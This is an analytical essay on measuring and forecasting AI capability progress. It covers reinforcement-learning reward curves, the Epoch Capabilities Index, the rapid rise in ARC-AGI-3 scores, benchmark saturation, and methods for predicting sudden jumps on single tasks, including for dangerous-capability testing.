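When researchers average over a large and varied set of problems, reinforcement learning usually looks much smoother. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the average reward with nearly the same curve as *EdgeBench*, but used compute instead of time and allowed the model to start above zero:

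R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of the training data, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

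Their fits normally leave out the first 1,500 hours, because including those hours made the curves less stable, so the fits provide little evidence about jumps near the beginning. The smooth average is also compatible with the jump that Sun and colleagues found. A set of 1,000 varied problems will probably include many that the model can sometimes solve from the start, and the others can become solvable at different times.

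As with *EdgeBench*, a good fit doesn't establish the shape of the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model for 200 steps, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and programming. A log-sigmoid curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fit the results with an average R² above 0.99. When training continued to step 350, the mathematics copy stayed closer to the straight line, while the copy trained on both subjects levelled off as the log-sigmoid predicted. Results on single benchmarks were less regular than their average.

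Cheng and colleagues also found that the average pass rate can rise while the model becomes unable to solve some problems. After training, models often solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row before training. Some became solvable, and some of those later became unsolvable again.

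*PRISM* (2026) tracked programming problems that the model Granite-3.3 had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, and their average pass rate rose steadily during training. This is weak evidence against jumps on single problems, because the average could also rise steadily if the problems jumped at different times. Some problems may also have started slightly above zero, since 16 attempts can easily miss a low pass rate.

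Whether pass rates jump together, as they did on the Manufactoria puzzles, probably depends largely on whether the problems share a strategy. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the average pass rate on 60 hard mathematics problems rose from 10% to 28% after the model had found some correct solutions. But learning to solve one of them didn't noticeably help with other hard problems. If a model has to find a separate solution to each problem, there is no shared strategy that would raise all the pass rates at once.

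## What combined capability indices show and hide

The reward curves and time horizons in the last two sections each come from one collection of tasks, so they stop being useful once models solve most of those tasks. The research group Epoch AI compares models over a longer period by combining dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen fairly steadily, even though models went from solving almost none of the tasks in some benchmarks to solving almost all of them within months.

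### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They treat a model's score on a benchmark as a logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. This is the same curve as for single tasks, with 1/α in place of s, but it describes a whole benchmark. Ho and colleagues take a gentle slope as a sign that the tasks vary in difficulty, though it could also mean that the chance of success on each task rises gradually with ability.

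They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about seven per model. A program searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test. Epoch AI rescaled the numbers for the published index and now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

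Two benchmarks can share a scale as long as some models have taken both. Suppose α is 0.25 for each, and one model scores 73% on test A and 2% on test B. The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 1.0 and −3.9. Dividing the difference by 0.25 makes test B about 20 points harder than test A. If the model had scored 1% or 3% on test B, the gap would have been 22 or 18 points, so a very low score gives only a rough estimate. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

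### A long line from short curves

Suppose a new model comes out each year with 14 points more ability than the last, and three tests have difficulties of 130, 150 and 170. With α still at 0.25, the scores are:

| Model's ability | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 134 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 148 | 99% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 162 | 100% | 95% | 12% |
| 176 | 100% | 100% | 82% |

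Each test distinguishes between models for only two or three years, but estimated ability keeps rising by 14 points a year because a harder test takes over as an easier one saturates. Continuing the estimates past the last row would require a still harder test D.

The ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks has developed in a similar way. GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on each of the first two versions and 7.8% on the third, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The series' makers plan to release a fourth version in early 2027.

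The method uses no dates, so it doesn't guarantee a straight line over time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the published scale had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The November issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, lists scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

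Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025. At 14 points a year, the trend would reach 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend. But the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so one record isn't strong evidence that the trend has changed.

### From under 1% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3

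*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of small video games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%.

The next table combines launch results from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* with later results from Alberto, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the adapted setup, the software around the model preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

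| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The intermediate scores show that this was a very fast climb rather than a single step. GPT-5.5 came out about five months before ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results. If ability rose at a constant rate over that time, a logistic curve through the two models' standard scores goes from 10% to 90% in just under four months. That rise covers about five points on the ECI, compared with about 18 for each test in the invented example.

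Ho and colleagues interpret such a steep slope to mean that the tasks are similar in difficulty. This is plausible because the developers kept only games that ordinary people could solve, usually within minutes, and every game requires exploring, working out the rules, choosing a goal and planning. But the developers also required the games to have different rules, and the later levels of each game combine ideas from the earlier ones. If those later levels are much harder for models, the levels' thresholds should be spread out.

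### Other explanations for the climb

The scoring could make the climb look steeper than it was. To score a completed level, the number of actions a human needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared, up to a cap. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit. If successive models needed 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 times as many actions as people, they would score 1%, 4%, 16% and 64%. Each model after the first would have halved the number of actions, but the last would look like a breakthrough.

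This probably isn't why the first models scored so low. The Decoder reported a plan to stop models at five times the human count. With that limit, every completed level would earn at least 4%, so a score under 1% would mean the model had failed to complete levels worth more than three quarters of the total credit.

The human baseline also seems to have changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players. *VISTA* (2026) describes an official scoring program that uses the upper median of the players who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the new baseline allowed 50% more actions, the same run would score at most 2.25 times as much. That could raise a score of 0.4% to 0.9%, still far below 70%.

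Memory made a much bigger difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapted setup. Constantin (2026) credits the surrounding software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the model must have improved too, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help. Memory seems to be a shared requirement, like the answer format on MMLU. A model that keeps losing track of what it has learned will do badly on many games, even if they otherwise vary widely in difficulty.

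Perception could be another shared requirement. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning on this benchmark. But The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently see the first game well enough to play it, though two games are very little evidence.

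Training on similar puzzles could also have lowered many thresholds at once. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers had trained models on many puzzles resembling those in the two earlier benchmarks, whether on purpose or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the new games are public and the other 110 are not. The public games have 183 levels in total. Hiding games prevents models from memorising them, but doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones.

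To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need every model in the table to attempt each level several times. They could count completed levels without the squared penalty and give the older models the adapted setup. If scores then rose gradually from one older model to the next, memory and scoring caused much of the jump. If scores still rose steeply, and models began to pass most levels at about the same ability, the levels' similar difficulty would be a better explanation. Testing the models on new games of a very different type would help show how much their scores depended on practice.

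### When points are not equal units

A one-point gain on a benchmark can represent more progress near the top of the scale than in the middle. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 51% raises the log odds by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.70 and so requires almost 18 times as large a gain in ability. The ECI corrects for this if scores follow a logistic curve. It can still be wrong near the top, because faulty questions may keep even a perfect model below 100%.

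But the index's own points may not be equal either, which is the same objection that critics raise against time horizons. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The formula for the score then becomes

score / (1 − score) = (A/B)^α

This predicts exactly the same scores as before, but if C rises in a straight line, A grows exponentially. Benchmark results alone can't show whether progress is really linear or exponential, so the straight line in the ECI doesn't mean that models' underlying capability improves by an equal amount each year.

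One reply is to express ability in more familiar units. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), although a doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability either. They also express progress in compute, estimating that the amount needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Computing operations can at least be counted, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold one depending on the model family they used.

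Another reply is that some conclusions don't need equal units. The index can still show which of two models is stronger, how many months one developer is behind another, or whether the pace has suddenly changed. Any smooth stretching of the scale multiplies the rates just before and just after a given moment by the same factor, so if ability suddenly starts rising twice as fast, the rate also doubles at that moment on the stretched scale. But stretching the scale can create or remove a gradual speed-up.

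### How many benchmarks have saturated?

An index needs benchmarks that still distinguish between models, and many no longer do. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

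The index is close to 1 when the leading models' scores are too similar to tell apart, whether or not those scores are near 100%. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the leaders are all stuck at 40% can get a high rating. They call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

The count of 29 also depends on a judgement about test size. The standard error is calculated as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose the top and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. Treating these as 100 questions gives an index of about 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the index is close to zero, because a two-point gap on such a large test is unlikely to be luck.

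When Akhtar and colleagues redid the calculation with the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. Their evidence is therefore better for which benchmarks are more saturated than for how many are saturated.

The clearest pattern was that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference on its own could easily be chance. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no detectable difference. Keeping the test questions private didn't either, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

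If a benchmark is a fair test of some skill and every leading model scores 99%, the models have probably mastered that skill. But once a benchmark is saturated in this way, the index depends more on newer tests, whose difficulty is harder to estimate.

### The choice of tasks shapes the curve

A benchmark's relative difficulty comes from the data, but people choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same. They used whole-benchmark scores because results on individual questions often weren't available.

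A single number also hides differences between models of similar overall ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than their estimated ability predicted, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. An index with more image tests would therefore favour Gemini models, and a company that wants to automate programming would learn more from the programming results than from the index.

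Task choice can determine whether progress appears to speed up. Ho and colleagues found that the best scores began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. This was a few months before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common. However, their method also falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time in artificial data that had none, so the result needs support from other measures.

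Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found speed-ups around that time on other measures, but not on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks recent reinforcement learning may have concentrated on other kinds of work. If so, progress sped up on the tasks developers trained for, but not on all tasks.

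Naam's broader criticism is that benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so nearly all benchmarks leave out messy work. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that can be marked this way. Adding more benchmarks of this type would make the index more precise without making it more representative.

The choice of models also affects what an index shows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models have gained ability about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a single step up, but that including unreleased models makes a lasting speed-up more likely. Anthropic's own version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI*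 that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

### When the average itself speeds up

An aggregate score is the share of thresholds below a model's ability, so two things determine how quickly it rises:

rate of rise = density of thresholds × rate at which ability grows

The score can rise faster because models have reached a range where many thresholds lie close together, or because ability has started to grow faster. In the first case, one benchmark climbs steeply while others keep rising at the same rate as before. In the second, most measures should speed up at about the same time. ARC-AGI-3 could be an example of either or both.

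OpenAI's record of loss at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, may be an example of the second. In its November 2026 note *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and each figure is an average over very many predictions. Scattered jumps on single predictions would mostly average out, so if the measurements are right, a large share of the predictions must have improved faster over the same months.

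thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. The fall from 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a later model means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Most of that rise came in 2026.

Some of the contrast may be due to how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokenizer produced longer ones and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the measurements would leave out some of the earlier progress. That would make the speed-up look too large, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so quickly afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and thezvi notes that OpenAI used only a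 small amount of test text.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI helping with the work. These causes could affect nearly every prediction at once, and averaging can't smooth out a change they all share.

The factor of seven doesn't mean that models have become useful seven times faster. Between 2023 and 2025, reasoning and reinforcement learning greatly improved benchmark results, but they don't reduce pretraining loss. From Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2, the ECI rose by 20 points in a year, about 1.4 times the earlier rate. Loss also has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. As models approach it, the same small fall in loss may bring a larger gain in ability than it did before.

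Faster growth in ability also makes jumps on single tasks look sharper when plotted against time. Suppose a task's pass rate rises from 10% to 90% over five ECI points. If ability grows by 14 points a year, that rise takes a little over four months. At twice that rate, it takes about two months, so it is more likely to happen between one release and the next.

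## Can a jump on a single task be predicted?

If a steadily rising average were a good guide to particular tasks, researchers should be able to use earlier models' scores to forecast which tasks the next model will start to solve. Since 2022, they have tried to make such forecasts using past scores, results on other tasks, and successes too rare to show up in a normal test.

### Does one gain predict the next?

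*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a forum post from May 2022, tested whether the BIG-bench task sets that improved most between a small Gopher model and one with 7 billion parameters also improved most between 7 billion and 280 billion. The correlation was about zero, as it was for the subjects in MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in the gains from 62 to 540 billion. Using log odds instead of percentages for Gopher made no difference.

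The author had expected a positive correlation, because some tasks should be easier to learn than others. Some readers blamed noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The author replied that noise alone would make the correlation negative, at −0.5. If the middle model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. The smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation. Noise and real differences between tasks could cancel out, but the author doubted that this would happen in every set of results.

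Other readers pointed out that S-shaped curves could give the same result. One gain predicts the next only if the middle model is partway up the curve. If the climb is short compared with the gap between models, that will be true of few tasks. Suppose every task jumps in a single step, and a tenth of the tasks jump in each of the two intervals. A task that has already jumped can't jump again, so the correlation between the two gains is −0.11. With about 60 tasks, that is hard to distinguish from zero, even though every task follows a regular curve.

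The post therefore shows that a task's latest gain poorly predicts its next one, but not that the task is unpredictable. One reader found that the MMLU accuracies of three smaller models explained only 8% of the variation in the largest model's accuracy. But the smaller models scored close to chance, so their scores contained little information. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* instead fitted curves to model size and amount of training data. Single benchmark tasks were less predictable than overall performance, but the forecasts still beat both chance and a simple average for each task.

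### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more successful forecast. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. It assumed that the negative logarithm of each problem's pass rate, averaged over problems, falls as a power law in compute.

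This formula works only if every problem has a pass rate above zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. According to the report, very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate.

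This is good evidence that progress can be regular over a thousandfold increase in compute once models sometimes succeed. But it doesn't cover the 15 excluded problems, where a jump from zero was most likely. The forecasts were also for groups of problems, so errors on single problems could have cancelled out.

### Many models on one scale

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used models' results on other tasks to predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They collected the scores of 77 open models on eight common benchmarks. Three measures that combined these scores captured about 97% of the differences between the models. The first was roughly an overall average, the second emphasised reasoning and the third programming. To predict each task, they fitted a logistic curve to a weighted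 sum of the three.

They normally fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, and tested it on the other 30. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The next table follows from the published formulas for the four main tasks. It expresses a model's ability as the training compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it. The last column gives the fitted curve's score at the ability limit for the weaker models. The researchers lowered that limit to a quarter of its usual value for the two arithmetic tasks because too many of the weaker models already scored near 100%.

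| | Operations at a 50% score | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% | Score at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10²² | 6-fold | 16% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10²³ | 95-fold | 18% |
| Word unscrambling | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 157-fold | 9% |
| Persian questions | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 78-fold | 2% |

The forecasts for the stronger models were accurate on all four tasks, and much better than forecasts from training compute alone. But the best of the weaker models already had some success, and scores on three of the four tasks improved over a very wide range of compute. The scores are also averages, not pass rates on single questions.

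Ruan and colleagues plot their forecast errors and describe several misses. The forecast for IPA Transliterate, which involves phonetic symbols, didn't match the actual trend. They suspect that the eight benchmarks didn't cover the skill this task requires. For the Persian questions, so few weaker models did better than guessing that the range of plausible forecasts was wide. They also made forecasts from training compute within a single model family. For both Qwen1.5 and OPT, the forecast was good for one task and bad for another.

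These curves can't give the date when an ability will arrive, for two reasons. First, researchers need a new model's scores on the eight benchmarks to place it on the scale, so they have to either wait for the model or forecast those scores too. Second, a model's overall average isn't enough to predict its score on a task. For three-digit subtraction, the programming measure had a weight of 39.6 and the overall average only 6.0. Models differ less on the programming measure, which partly offsets the difference in weights, but two models with the same average could still get very different subtraction scores.

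### Finding one success in 10,000

A pass rate of 1 in 10,000 looks like zero on a normal test, but researchers can detect it if they run the task often enough. With a true pass rate of p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.0001, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

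A model with a pass rate of p needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model fails n times in a row, its true pass rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a pass rate of about 3%.

On the logistic curve, the pass rate is 1 in 10,000 when ability is 9.2 times s below the threshold, and it climbs from 10% to 90% as ability rises by 4.4 times s. If that climb takes six months, 30,000 attempts made about a year before the pass rate reaches 50% would probably include at least one success. This assumes that ability grows steadily and that the curve keeps its shape at very low pass rates.

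In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from those of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion. They ran each smaller model on each problem until it had succeeded once or twice, or had made up to about 100,000 attempts. If it took K attempts to get r successes, they estimated the pass rate as r/K.

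Their formula comes from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, the pass rate is

p = e^(−c·N^(−α))

so ln(−ln p) plotted against ln N is a straight line. They fitted a separate line for each problem. For problems with too few successes, they used the loss on the right answer to help estimate the pass rate.

| | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
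|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second model series | 4.402% | 4.279% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | +19% |

The error of 0.05% is the smallest of the four and must be partly luck. Still, the forecasts were close, even though an ordinary test would have shown almost nothing on the last two tasks. The main weakness is that the 2.4-billion model was only 1.6 times as large as the next-largest model and still solved at most 6% of any set. The experiment shows that researchers can track the slow early rise in performance, but it doesn't test a forecast of the jump itself.

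### When the necessary skill is missing

Hu and colleagues also studied eight tasks in which a model has to follow an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the pass rate rose faster and faster compared with the formula. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers could fit curves to the results on the first five tasks afterwards, but they didn't predict those results.

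They proved that needing several steps in a row doesn't explain this pattern. If success at each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task, so progress slows. They suggest instead that a model may have two ways of solving the task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster.

Suppose the first method solves a task once in 1,000 attempts at first, and its pass rate doubles with each new model. The second method starts at once in a million attempts, and its pass rate grows tenfold with each model. By the seventh model, the second method works almost every time. But nearly all the successes in the first four models come from the first method, so a forecaster who saw only those models would probably expect the seventh to succeed less than 10% of the time. Hu and colleagues' data fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't look for the two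 methods inside the models.

Sometimes there are no early successes to measure. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the Manufactoria puzzles in 128 attempts each, but training with the right sequence of rewards later raised its success rate to nearly 100%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses earlier data in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted 140 programming-contest problems 10,000 times each and never solved 87 of them. Some of those 87 may be impossible for the model, and others may have pass rates of up to about 0.03%.

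Attempts take a lot of compute, so Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, allocate more of them to the problems that are hardest for the model, where each attempt is most informative. They then fit a distribution of pass rates, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did, to forecast how many problems the model would solve with many more attempts. In their tests, this was more accurate than earlier methods.

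But Singh and Singh show that such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed distribution of pass rates. Suppose a model attempts each task 16 times and leaves half of them unsolved. If those tasks are impossible, half will still be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If instead every task has a pass rate of 4.2%, practically none will be. Counting how many tasks the model solved once, twice or more helps narrow this down, but it can't separate distributions that differ only in very small pass rates. In four real data sets, 16 attempts per task left the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor that ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600. More attempts at each task can reduce this uncertainty, but adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove it.

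One school mathematics problem in those data shows why. The model solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts, but every other problem more than 20% of the time. Sixteen attempts at the hard problem would all fail 98% of the time. The share of these problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts was at least 85 times the estimate from the kind of distribution that Kazdan and colleagues recommend.

These forecasts cover repeated attempts by the same model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly estimates how the risk of a rare harmful response grows as people use a model more. This helps in deciding how widely to release a model, but it doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

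### How reliable are task forecasts now?

Many researchers now forecast benchmark scores from pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmarks from an earlier study that took this approach. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped. Each benchmark score averages over many questions, so forecasts for single questions would probably be even less reliable.

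Small changes in the experiment could alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results at the same loss. But some of the irregularity came from limited data. One project found no trend on BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while the project with a wider range did find one.

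*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable forecasts for particular tasks as a challenge, partly because smaller models often all get the same low score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if their training data are the same. That helps with forecasts when a developer is only making a model bigger, but developers often change the data as well.

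Another approach is to make the jump happen in weaker models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that training models further on a task does this, much as extra practice did on MMLU. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This forecasts a jump, but over a much shorter range than OpenAI's thousandfold forecast, which was for problems that smaller models could already solve.

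### What a failed safety test tells us

Developers test whether their models can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, its true pass rate is probably below 6%. This is some reassurance if the model makes only a single unsupervised attempt, but someone who can make hundreds of attempts and recognise a success may still get the help they want.

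A score of zero on a safety test is weak evidence about the next model. By the rough estimate for METR's software tasks, a typical pass rate takes 6 to 11 months to rise from 10% to 90%, and about as long to rise from 1% to 50% on the same curve. A model that never succeeds at a dangerous task in testing could therefore have a successor within a year that usually does. Dangerous tasks may improve at a different rate, but a score of zero is no reason to expect slower improvement.

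Even when an index rises steadily, a jump on a single task is hard to predict. Suppose METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and we knew how long a dangerous task took skilled people. In GPT-5's results, the thresholds of tasks of equal length had a standard deviation of about three doublings. If that is still true, roughly a third of tasks of that length would become solvable more than 11 months earlier or later than the trend suggests. Measuring the trend more precisely would not help, because the uncertainty comes from differences between the tasks.

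Trials that measure how much a model helps people cause harm can take months, which makes it hard to keep up with frequent releases. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting this help for each new model as a weighted sum of its benchmark scores, with the weights estimated from past trials. Researchers would run new trials as spot checks, or when the forecast passed a set limit.

This would save time on minor updates, but it is least reliable for sudden jumps, which matter most. If older models gave people hardly any help, the past trials contain little information about when that would change. The benchmarks may also miss a skill that a harmful task depends on, as they seem to have done with IPA Transliterate. The weighted sum would then stay below the limit while the danger rose, and only a spot check could reveal the error.

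### The case for early warnings

Measuring the steps towards an ability could give more warning than the final score does. Testers can give partial credit, count rare successes, train a model further on the task, or look inside the model for the mechanism behind the ability. To give useful warning, a measurement has to change well before the ability appears, and it should not change in models that never gain the ability.

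In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested forecasts against both requirements. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starts. All of them learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, but at different times, between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. This agrees with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found in the Pythia models.

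Before a model can copy in this way, one of its attention heads usually learns to look at the previous token. Howe found that copying typically appeared 975 steps after this head formed, a gap of about 15% of the training time. He used half the models to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within that range in all 15 of the others. With the rule fixed in advance, the range was also right for all ten models of a new, wider design and for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

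Training loss ranked the models equally well by when they would learn to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But it typically gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. The slight improvement in copying before the jump had no useful relationship with when the jump came. A test of the models' behaviour alone could therefore have shown some early progress without showing when the jump would come.

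The delay between the warning and the jump depended on how the model was trained, so a fixed delay of 975 steps didn't always work. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step had a similar effect. Across 80 models, the warning came about 84% of the way to the jump, so a proportional rule worked better. If the warning came at step 5,000, the jump would be expected around step 5,900.

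Howe also looked for false alarms. He trained ten models on data that never repeated a sequence, so they had no reason to learn copying, and none triggered the warning. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another purpose, and all ten models that could not learn to copy triggered the warning. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms and still gave about 1,900 steps of warning.

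The same attention head also formed before the copying ability in public models from the Pythia and OLMo families, so the order isn't unique to his small models. But each public model had only one training run, which isn't enough to test forecasts of the timing. Howe limits his claim to abilities whose internal precursor is already known. To use this method in a safety test, a developer would have to know which mechanism comes before the dangerous ability. To check for false alarms, the developer would also need models that have the mechanism but lack the ability.
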